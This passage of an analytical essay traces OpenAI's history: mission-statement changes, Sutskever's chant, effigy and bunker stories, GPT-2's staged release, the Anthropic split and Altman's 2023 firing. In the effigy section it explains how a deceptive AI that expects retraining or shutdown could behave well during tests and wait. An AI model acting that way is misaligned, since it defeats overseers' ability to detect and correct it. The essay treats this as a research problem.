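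Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stands by the clause and to describe any preparations for using it. The campaign noted that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it views the obligation.

### Newer principles and the missing "safely"

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, with the stop-and-assist clause intact, but OpenAI now also has a second set of principles. In April, Altman (2026) listed five in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda in June, it said that these five guide its work.

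Some of the Charter survives in the five operating principles. Altman promises to resist the concentration of power, and defends buying huge amounts of computing as a way to make everyone prosperous, much as OpenAI once defended it as a way to stay at the cutting edge. But he doesn't promise that OpenAI will stop competing with anyone. Instead, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This might be more useful than the old clause when there are several leading laboratories, because it doesn't depend on picking one worthy rival. It is also much easier to keep, since Altman doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular action or say what would trigger it. He promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he doesn't explain in the document how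 they relate to the Charter.

OpenAI's description of its mission has changed more often. As a tax-exempt nonprofit it has to describe its mission or main activities in an annual return to the US tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether it still deserves the exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found these changes:

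| Tax year | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
| 2018 | OpenAI removes the lines about working in a larger community and sharing its plans |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and deploy safe AI technology |
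| 2022 | OpenAI adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | A single sentence replaces the whole text: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The return for 2024 became public in November 2025, just after the recapitalisation. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that it no longer included the word "safely", and the deletion became a news story. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier return had included the word. Willison compared the returns and found it in only two, those for 2022 and 2023, although earlier ones referred to safe AI in other words.

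The deletion is limited evidence of a change of heart. The new sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, which never included "safely" either, and OpenAI still promises in the Charter to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Somebody may have just replaced an old description with the standard one. But the tax return is a legal document in a way that the Charter's web page is not, and OpenAI chose a version that doesn't mention safety for the 2024 return.

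OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the description of its mission in its tax return for 2024, the year it announced its plan to give investors ordinary shares. The phrase had been there from the start. It was still in the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, after four years of capped profits and a multibillion-dollar partnership with Microsoft.

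## "Feel the AGI", the burned effigy and the bunker

Most of OpenAI's best-known rituals came from its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. People who worked with him say he kept repeating the slogan "Feel the AGI", burned a wooden effigy at a leadership retreat, and planned a bunker for OpenAI's scientists.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported the slogan and the effigy in *The Atlantic* on 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever had just helped remove a popular chief executive, so angry colleagues had a motive to make him sound strange. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted in *20th November 2023* that the article drew on Hao's research for a book. Some of her interviews therefore probably predate the firing, but readers can't tell which. The bunker story followed in May 2025, when *The Atlantic* published an adaptation of the finished book, *Empire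 of AI*.

### A chant at the holiday party

Sutskever constantly repeated the phrase "Feel the AGI", according to Hao and Warzel, who took it to mean that OpenAI was close to its goal. He led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, in a San Francisco science museum.

The party probably took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's first huge success. Staff at many companies would have shouted something at a party like that, so the chant is weaker evidence of belief than it would have been in 2016, when OpenAI had little to celebrate.

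The chant is the easiest of the three stories to accept, because everyone at the party could have contradicted it. But Hao and Warzel don't say how many people joined in or whether they were laughing.

Later accounts disagree about where the chant happened. samuel2 writes in *The AGI Phenomenon*, a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, that Sutskever led chants at team meetings. At least one other retelling places the chant at a retreat, possibly because the writer confused it with the effigy burning. They could all be right, since Sutskever repeated the phrase constantly and may well have started more than one chant. The holiday party has the best support because Hao and Warzel named a specific occasion and published within a year of it.

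Sutskever also reportedly asked job candidates whether they felt the AGI. *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a news video made the day the article appeared, attributes the story to a researcher who ended up at Google DeepMind. One person's account doesn't show that it was a standard question. If Sutskever asked it often, it may have mattered more than the chant. OpenAI already attracted people who expected AGI soon, and the question, coming from the chief scientist, could have filtered out some of the doubters who applied anyway.

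Other people used the phrase in different ways. Hao and Warzel reported that staff made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for the company's Slack. That sounds like an office joke, though people can use the same emoji to tease a colleague or to encourage them. Jan Leike used the slogan in earnest when he resigned in May 2024, telling colleagues to learn to feel the AGI. A year later, Al-Sibai's mocking Futurism story, *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, used "Feel The AGI" as a heading without explaining it.

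On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the phrase became a compliment. The person who started the thread *What is the best / most proper definition of “Feeling the AGI”* uses it for friends who realise where the world is heading, but struggles to define it. One suggestion is that you feel the AGI if the consequences you infer from it are "not completely idiotic". By this definition, it isn't enough to imagine a better chatbot and some lost call-centre jobs; you have to imagine something more like billions of brilliant machines acting on their own.

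This distinction is useful, because people talk about AGI while picturing slightly better software. But it also makes it easy to treat disagreement as a failure of imagination. Someone who thought hard about billions of brilliant machines and concluded that nobody will build them this century might struggle to convince a believer that they had understood the idea.

### The effigy at Tenaya Lodge

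Hao has published two versions of the effigy story. In both, Sutskever burned a wooden figure at an offsite meeting for OpenAI's leaders, but the versions differ on the date and on what the figure stood for.

| | *The Atlantic*, November 2023 | *Empire of AI*, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When and where | A leadership offsite in 2023 | September 2022, at Tenaya Lodge, a hotel near Yosemite National Park |
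| What the figure stood for | An "unaligned" AI | An AGI that had seemed aligned and turned out to be deceitful |
| What the burning meant | OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles | OpenAI's duty to destroy such a system |

Sutskever had commissioned the figure from a local artist, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023). The article says *The Atlantic* got the story from two people familiar with the event, who may have watched the fire or only heard about it afterwards. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment, but the request was made outside US working hours.

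An unsigned review of Hao's book, *The Empire of AI*, describes Sutskever burning an effigy at two separate retreats, which could make both 2022 and 2023 correct. But the review is a second-hand summary, and the 2023 article would probably have mentioned two burnings. September 2022 is the safer date for the burning described in the book, because Hao had another year and a half to check and gives the month and the hotel's name.

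The accounts also differ in what the figure represents. In the 2023 version it could represent anyone's badly behaved AI, including a competitor's, while in the book it represents an AI that OpenAI built and that fooled its makers.

Alignment researchers worry about this case because ordinary testing may not catch it. Suppose a system has a goal its makers don't share, and can predict that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. Its best plan is to behave well during tests and wait. An honest system would also behave well, so its makers can't tell the two apart by their behaviour alone. They need other evidence, such as a way to read the system's internal computations, or a test that it doesn't recognise as a test.

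If the book is right, Sutskever's ceremony was about a fairly precise technical problem. It also assumed that OpenAI would build AGI and that its checks might fail.

OpenAI had recently built a model that seemed to bring AGI closer. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4, the successor to the model in the first ChatGPT, finished training "in August or so" of 2022, roughly a month before the offsite. He remembers spending the first week afterwards "just feeling the reality of it". The founders had dreamed about AGI for years, and now they could ask a machine almost anything and get a fairly sensible answer. It earned the top mark on a school biology exam meant to be at university level. Brockman was sure it would change the world within years, though not the next day.

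The dates are the only evidence that GPT-4 led to the effigy, and Brockman doesn't mention the effigy in connection with the model. Sutskever had also been making startling statements before GPT-4 existed, such as his public remark in February 2022 that some large AI models might be "slightly conscious". GPT-4 probably made the offsite's subject feel more urgent, but he may have planned to burn the effigy without it.

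Brockman gave this account four years later, in an interview to promote a new model, so he had reason to describe an old one as a turning point. But he also admitted misjudging ChatGPT, which makes his account more believable. OpenAI's staff were so taken with GPT-4 that they saw only flaws in GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT. The company had to pay about 200 testers to use the chatbot before its release, and Brockman did not expect the public to love it.

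The same people who felt that GPT-4 was the real thing felt almost nothing about GPT-3.5, which then amazed millions of people who had never seen GPT-4. How people feel about a model depends heavily on what they used the week before, so it is hard to treat such feelings as evidence about AGI. Brockman's confidence in GPT-4 turned out to be justified, but the exam results supported it better than the feeling did.

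### A bunker for the scientists

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever began explaining a plan to a group of new researchers. One of them describes the meeting in an extract from *The Atlantic* reproduced in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* When Sutskever said "Once we all get into the bunker", the researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and the core scientists would need protection. He added that getting into the bunker would be optional.

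Two other sources confirmed to Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned a bunker, but she doesn't write that they were at this meeting. The evidence that he talked about a bunker is therefore good, but the evidence for his exact words that day is weaker because it comes from one witness.

The witness, a researcher, also told Hao that Sutskever was among a group who believed building AGI would bring about "a rapture. Literally, a rapture". In some Christian traditions, the rapture is when God takes believers up to heaven at the end of the world. The word was the researcher's, and Hao doesn't quote Sutskever using it.

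Other outlets made the story neater as they repeated it. Al-Sibai wrote that the two confirming sources were in the room. In Fortune's *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) attributed Sutskever's remark that the bunker was optional to "people present at the time", though Hao had cited one person. They asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal hours and got no reply. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* combined the bunker with the rapture, which made it seem that Sutskever had proposed a shelter from an apocalypse that AGI would trigger.

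The original version is less odd, because Sutskever was worried that governments would come after the scientists and wanted the bunker ready before AGI was released. If you believe a small group is about to finish the most valuable technology ever made, it makes sense to ask who might kidnap them, threaten them or steal their work. During the Second World War, the United States kept its atomic scientists in a guarded town in New Mexico, and Altman had proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015.

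The bunker would still have gaps as a security plan. It might stop foreign agents, but it would do little against the American government, which could order OpenAI to hand over the technology. It would also protect people more obviously than it would protect the model, which thieves could copy over a network. None of these reports mentions a site, a budget or a builder.

Sutskever may have been partly joking, as "Of course, it's going to be optional" could be a deadpan line. But the new researcher did not recognise a joke, and Sutskever answered the question with a reason. Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever and is one of the founders of modern AI, told Hao that Sutskever had come to think AGI was imminent, and another person familiar with his thinking agreed. Her sources said that by then he had also begun to doubt that Altman should be in charge when it came.

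### Was it a religion?

Several critics think the chants and burnings reveal what OpenAI really was. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, an essay from that November, describes Altman's dismissal as a religious schism between one side willing to risk disaster to get AGI and another that feared it was building "God in a box". Both sides assumed AGI was coming. The essay adds that "many popes" lead this faith and respond to a crisis by believing harder.

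The essay is mostly a reading of public events. It cites no one who had attended a chant or a burning, and it ends with Altman leaving for Microsoft, though he was back at OpenAI within days. Hao knows the staff much better, and she reached a similar view. The review of her book quotes one employee who said that after AGI it would be "game over, like, the world will be perfect".

The serious version of the criticism is that OpenAI's belief in AGI was hard to argue with, and that this was useful to the company. The argument goes roughly as follows:

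- AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can easily show that a prediction about it has failed.
- Its believers expect it to bring either a perfect world or human extinction. Next to stakes that large, almost any present cost seems small.
- Believers spend their days with other believers, many of them brilliant, so doubt starts to look like a lack of insight.
- Outsiders' objections then confirm that the group is doing something bold.

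The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and says the promise of a transformed society is central to how AI companies attract investment. The article samuel2 summarises calls AGI a myth that persists for many of the same reasons as a conspiracy theory. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI's executives explain criticism as something that comes with ambition, and that public doubts after the release of GPT-5 in 2025 only made staff "more impervious to critiques". She has followed some employees for years and watched their beliefs change dramatically after they joined.

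This is good evidence that working at OpenAI strengthened people's belief in AGI, but it isn't evidence that the belief was false, because people can hold a true belief for bad social reasons. Sutskever also made testable predictions, and several were wrong, including his three-year deadline for robotics.

The GPT-5 example also does little to support the critics. Staff dismissed people who doubted that the models were still improving, and the models have since improved a great deal, so the staff were right about that, whatever their reasons. The critics have a better case against the claim that AGI will leave the world perfect, because better models alone can't show that it will.

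A more ordinary explanation is that people who work long hours together develop running jokes. The emoji supports this, as does the fact that the chant took place at a holiday party, where people are usually less serious. But I know of no published account in which a participant says the chant was a joke. The effigy also took more effort than most jokes, since Sutskever had to come up with the idea, find an artist, pay for the figure and bring it to a hotel.

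Sutskever has suggested a third explanation, though he wasn't talking about the rituals. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "it's very hard to feel the AGI", because people are trying to imagine systems that don't exist yet. He compared it to young people discussing what it is like to be old and frail, then going back to a life in which they are neither. On this view the slogan was a reminder to take seriously something that its listeners already accepted in theory. Sutskever knew the problem from experience, since he and Brockman had admitted to Musk in 2017 that they weren't seriously considering what success would mean.

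This explanation fits the effigy better than the others. The danger of a deceptive AGI is abstract, so a senior researcher can agree that it matters and still spend the whole year on other things. Watching a colleague burn an effigy of one is at least hard to forget, and safety instructors burn things in front of trainees for much the same reason.

The rituals may also have helped people cope. According to the review of Hao's book, she thinks religious language gives staff a way to handle the power and responsibility they think they have. Brockman described the same pressure to Stratechery in non-religious terms, saying that as the technology advanced, everyone at OpenAI felt "the weight of the world on them", even though they spent their days fixing bugs and getting upset about meetings.

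Colleagues disagreed about Sutskever's motives. *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere* quotes two people from OpenAI in the days after Altman's firing. One attributed Sutskever's behaviour to ego and a hunger for power, while the other thought he felt a "near sacred mandate" to avoid doom at any cost.

### What the effigy committed anyone to

The accounts of the burning do not explain how OpenAI would carry out a duty to destroy a deceptive AGI. They mention no test for deception, no level of suspicion that would be enough to act on, and no person who would make the decision.

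The biggest problem is the lack of a test for whether a system is lying. The effigy represented a system that OpenAI had already caught lying, which skips the hardest step, detecting the deception. In practice, the company would probably have a worrying result and its staff would argue about what it meant.

Some invented numbers show why the level of suspicion matters too. Suppose that one advanced model in a hundred is deceptive, and that a test catches 90% of deceptive models but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged model therefore has only about a 15% chance of being deceptive.

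Two people could have watched the fire, sincerely agreed with Sutskever, and still disagreed about whether OpenAI should destroy an AGI that has a 15% chance of secretly working against its makers. That risk is terrifying, but the model is probably honest, it may have cost a fortune to build, and a competitor may be a few months behind with a model that nobody has tested as carefully.

They might also disagree about who should decide. In 2022 the nonprofit's board had formal control of OpenAI, but its members would have depended on the researchers to tell them that something was wrong. "Destroy" also needs a definition, because a model is a file that people can copy, and OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres. Finding and deleting every copy would be much harder than burning one wooden figure.

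The bylaws Altman was planning in 2015 were much duller than the rituals, but they would have done more, because they would at least have required the board to approve a dangerous release. The Charter's stop-and-assist clause is vague, but it suggests what would trigger it.

Sutskever might fairly reply that a ceremony doesn't need the detail of a policy. The people at the offsite were also the ones who would have had to decide whether to keep a suspicious model, and watching the burning might have made it harder for them to argue later for keeping one because it was profitable. That is plausible, but it can't be checked because OpenAI has never publicly faced the choice.

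How Sutskever spent his time is better evidence that he meant it. He had worked for most of his career on making AI more capable, but by the summer of 2023, according to Hao, he was spending half his time on safety.

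## GPT-2 and the split that produced Anthropic

Sutskever saw the arrival of AGI as a reason to work on safety, but it could equally be a reason to hurry. OpenAI's leaders drew both conclusions, sometimes in the same document. In 2019 the company held back its text-writing program GPT-2 while raising money to build much stronger systems. At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and six colleagues left to found Anthropic.

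### Two conclusions from one belief

The argument for building AGI first has four premises:

- AGI is likely to arrive soon.
- Somebody will build it, whatever any one laboratory does.
- Whoever builds it first will largely decide how people use it and who benefits.
- OpenAI would be more careful with that power than its likely rivals.

So OpenAI should try to be first. The argument for waiting starts in the same place:

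- AGI is likely to arrive soon.
- An AGI that its makers can't control could be a catastrophe for everyone.
- Researchers are learning to make AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it.
- If a laboratory holds back, the world gets more time to close that gap.

On this view, a laboratory should not build or release much stronger systems until safety research catches up. Few people at OpenAI held either view in its pure form, and the Charter combines the two. In it, OpenAI promises both to stay at the cutting edge and to stop competing with a careful rival.

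The build-first argument depends heavily on the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. Altman made that claim to Musk in 2015. Brockman gave a more careful version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, arguing that inventors have little control over when a technology arrives but can influence the conditions it starts under. There is some historical precedent for this, as Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

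But "somebody will build it" could mean within a few years or within a century, and only the first is a reason to rush. OpenAI's staff also thought that most of their field was wrong about AGI, which would mean that most of the field wasn't racing them to build it. DeepMind was the obvious exception. One serious competitor is enough for a race, but it is also feasible to negotiate with only one.

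GPT-2 was a small test of the weakest premise in the argument for waiting, which is that one laboratory can gain time by holding back. If the others carry on, the careful laboratory may just lose its influence over what happens.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with a page of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

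OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. None of these involves an AI escaping human control, and the connection with AGI was indirect. OpenAI quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less in future, and said GPT-2 might be the beginning of that. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and said AI researchers would eventually need to agree on what to publish.

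In May, OpenAI changed its position from withholding the full model to a "staged release" of bigger and bigger versions, MIT Technology Review reported. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

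The public therefore waited almost nine months for the full GPT-2, although OpenAI shared it with selected research partners from May.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August, lists three main findings:

- Coordination is difficult but possible. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-size copy to the public. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases of their own.
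- People believe synthetic text. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.
- Detection is hard. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but existing ones reached only the low to mid 90s.

The Cornell result is less alarming than it looks, because a person had picked some of the samples that readers saw. OpenAI had been most worried about machines producing deceptive text at scale, but this was closer to a test of one propagandist using the model. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

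Many researchers thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was for publicity. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of Hao's 2020 profile, mentions critics who accused OpenAI of overdramatising the model by withholding the code. The Next Web's *OpenAI's struggles expose tensions between profit and purpose* linked to a story about the "scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI hadn't used in its announcement.

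GPT-2 was good publicity, and OpenAI probably overestimated the danger, but neither means that its worry was fake. The timing looks convenient, since OpenAI opened itself to investors a month after announcing the model. It had also chosen the published samples by hand, as it admitted in a footnote, and it ended its section on release strategy by saying it was hiring. But a company that only wanted attention had no need to admit that other researchers could reproduce the model, or to spend months studying misuse with four universities and institutes.

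Seven people signed the original GPT-2 announcement in early 2019. They included Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI until 2024, and three future founders of Anthropic: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Jack Clark, who worked on policy. People on both sides of the later split supported holding back the model.

### What holding back achieved

OpenAI's restraint influenced other laboratories, at least for a while. Besides the two groups that copied staged release, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. But later in August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, and NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, had by then trained a version more than five times as large. OpenAI delayed the public release of one kind of model by about half a year but seems to have done very little to slow the development of better ones.

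The copies of GPT-2 mainly show that a laboratory can't keep a lead for long once it has announced what it did. OpenAI had published a paper on the method and shown that it worked, and copying a known success is much easier than betting on an unproven idea. The copies therefore don't prove that somebody else would have built GPT-2 if OpenAI hadn't.

AGI might be different, because few organisations could afford to copy a system that cost billions of dollars. So few organisations could reach an agreement more easily, but each would also gain far more by breaking it.

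A larger test began in September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Over 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei's proposal that companies slow down together avoids the main weakness of acting alone. However, putting the agreement into practice is harder than endorsing it, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed.

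### Money, secrecy and speed

To someone who accepts the build-first argument, many apparent betrayals of OpenAI's founding ideals look like duties. The first builder will need enormous amounts of computing power, so OpenAI has to raise money. A laboratory that publishes everything gives away its lead, so OpenAI has to keep some secrets. A laboratory that comes second has failed, however careful it is, so OpenAI has to move fast.

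Altman argued to staff, in a vision document that Hao quotes in her book, that OpenAI would have failed at its mission if somebody else built AGI first and misused it, so it almost certainly had to make rapid technical progress. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which made it the "preferred partner" for commercialising its research. *OpenAI Under Fire* says that OpenAI had begun keeping some projects quiet, making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press.

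An earlier fundraising idea took the argument further than most staff would accept. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever came up with a "Countries Plan" to auction the rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers, according to five sources who spoke to Kevin Roose. They reasoned that governments would eventually take such a technology from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and use the money to build it. Roose interviewed more than 150 people for his September 2026 article on the split in *The Atlantic*, which 龙 summarises in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*.

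The plan relied on the same inevitability premise, with governments in place of rival laboratories. Amodei was appalled, and in December 2017 he told Brockman, Sutskever and other leaders by email that it would make an arms race worse and undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told *The Atlantic* that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

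Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* also reported the idea, in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. In their account, Amodei had hired an adviser who suggested that OpenAI could help companies and governments coordinate on AI, and Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. The possible customers were the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China would be tantamount to treason, and he considered quitting. Given the two separate investigations, people at OpenAI very likely discussed something like this, but the company's denial leaves open how close it came to being a plan.

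People on both sides of the split favored secrecy. Amodei pushed for reviews of "information hazards", knowledge that could be dangerous if it spread, while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research. He kept much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private, and he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. These details come from a report by The Information, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates into Chinese. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory is keeping secrets to protect its lead or to protect the world, and the people inside may not always know either.

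The same report has the clearest example of AGI belief slowing OpenAI down. Before GPT-3 began training, Amodei's safety team worried that it might reach AGI, and their concern delayed the Microsoft investment for months. GPT-3 wrote much better text than GPT-2 but was nowhere near AGI. Anyone who wants to wait for safety has to expect false alarms like this, and each one makes the next warning less persuasive.

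### Altman's "tribes"

In a 2019 email to staff, Altman called the factions at OpenAI "tribes". Hao's book divides the company into an exploratory research group that wanted to extend what AI could do, a safety group, and a start-up group that wanted to move quickly and make products.

Many in the safety group were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's *Empire of AI*, explains their reasoning through expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be, so a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as certainly killing 80 million. Someone who thinks AGI will probably go well can therefore still want to delay it.

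Safety staff could be hard to work with. According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, former colleagues remembered Amodei saying that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right. "Because of safety" became a quick way to win any argument, which annoyed people on other teams. Their complaint was fair, but the build-first side could win arguments the same way by asking what would happen if someone worse got AGI first.

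The tribes also overlapped more than the labels suggest. Amodei, the person most worried about powerful AI, had done about as much as anyone at OpenAI to make it powerful. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, *Big Blob of Compute*, arguing that machine intelligence depends mostly on scale, and he then led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao lists several projects that began as safety research and later made OpenAI's products possible, including scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it grows, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

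### Seven people leave

Roose reports that by 2019 Amodei was thinking of leaving OpenAI and considered moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on scaling laws, suggested instead starting a company with the people who cared most about safety.

In 2020 Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying. Roose and *The Wall Street Journal* report different ones, though Amodei may well have made all of them:

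- The safety team would be able to veto product launches. Amodei expected Altman to refuse, according to Roose.
- Amodei would report directly to the board.
- He would not have to work with Brockman.

Altman did not agree. The group hired lawyers and negotiated what they called a divorce. They could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, and in return promised not to poach anyone for a year afterwards. They could also take some internal research documents, and both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public.

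At an all-staff video meeting in December 2020, Amodei announced that he and six other leaders would set up an organisation focused on safety. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat. Then OpenAI removed all seven from the call, cut off their email and remotely locked their laptops. Several more employees left over the next few weeks.

Anthropic's founders gave safety as their reason for leaving. In his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies such as OpenAI, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He disagreed with OpenAI's direction, but he wasn't demanding that it stop building AI or even selling it.

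Hagey and Jin also found much ordinary office conflict. Amodei felt that Altman underplayed his contributions, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. He and Daniela kept Brockman off the language-model project. During one argument, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a 2023 press report in which three people familiar with the matter said that Amodei's group had asked the board to push Altman out, and left after this failed. The reports are hard to reconcile unless the attempt came after the argument or the denial was narrower than it sounds.

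For people who believed in AGI, asking whether Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety was partly the same as asking whether they left over power. If one company may soon control the most important technology in history, its chief executive's honesty matters a great deal. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites Hao's book as saying that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Belief in AGI raised the stakes of a workplace feud and made it easy for both sides to treat a personal grievance as a matter of principle.

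### What Amodei's notes added

*The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation tied this distrust to a specific safety promise. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's top safety demand in the 2019 Microsoft deal was to preserve the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft could veto the kind of merger the clause might require. If so, OpenAI had given an investor the power to block its most demanding promise about a year after making it.

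Roose tells the story slightly differently. Amodei had insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a future sale of OpenAI, since a sale was the most likely way for OpenAI to join a safer rival. Altman told him Microsoft wouldn't accept this. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the point to get the deal done or never raised it, and had then lied to him. In both versions Microsoft ended up with a veto. The accusation of lying rests mainly on Amodei's interpretation, and by then he was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him.

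According to the notes, Amodei was fighting over the clause in 2019, before Anthropic existed. This makes it harder to dismiss the safety complaints as something the company came up with later to sell itself.

Hao thinks the two sides differed more in style than in substance. She accepts that they disagreed fundamentally about how seriously to take the danger, but writes in *Gods and Demons* that both were "preaching from the same bible". In her account, although one side warned of catastrophe and the other promised utopia, both treated AGI as more or less certain and claimed the moral authority to keep it under the control of people like themselves.

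Her description understates some of the differences. A safety team with a veto over launches would have made OpenAI a very different company, and so would a Microsoft contract that left it free to merge with a rival. But she is right about what the departing group did next. They founded another laboratory to build powerful AI, rather than campaigning against AGI or doing only theoretical research. That choice makes most sense if you accept OpenAI's own build-first argument, that somebody will build it and the builders' character matters.

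In 2021, Amodei planned Anthropic as a research laboratory of about 50 people. It now has thousands of employees and competes with OpenAI for customers. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without their rivalry. Daniela Amodei told Roose that Anthropic's leaders wonder whether they might accidentally be making things worse.

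## The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

Amodei's group left OpenAI after losing trust in Altman. Sutskever also lost trust in him three years later, but tried to remove him instead of leaving. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors of the nonprofit fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a research centre. By Monday nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. Altman was chief executive again by late Tuesday, and of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

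The five days between Altman's firing and his reinstatement were the closest OpenAI has come to testing what the mission meant to its staff. The directors thought they were acting for the mission, and OpenAI had required employees to agree in writing that the mission came before their own money. It was a poor test, though, because the board barely explained to staff what Altman had done.

### Sutskever's reasons

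By the summer of 2023 Sutskever thought AGI was imminent, spent half his time on safety and talked about a bunker for the scientists. He had also lost confidence in OpenAI, according to Hao's article in *The Atlantic*, excerpted on Slashdot. Her sources said he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making it almost impossible to reach sound decisions about safety. He told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

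The complaint about slow research doesn't fit the common picture of Sutskever as someone trying to slow OpenAI down. He wanted OpenAI to reach AGI, with somebody else in charge when it did. A chief executive who tells colleagues conflicting things is a management problem that a successor can fix if AGI is decades away, but there may not be time for a successor if AGI is a few years away.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he expected that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would be very good at wielding power. He compared the choice to one between politicians and said it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. He said this two years after losing to Altman, so he may have been more hopeful in 2023.

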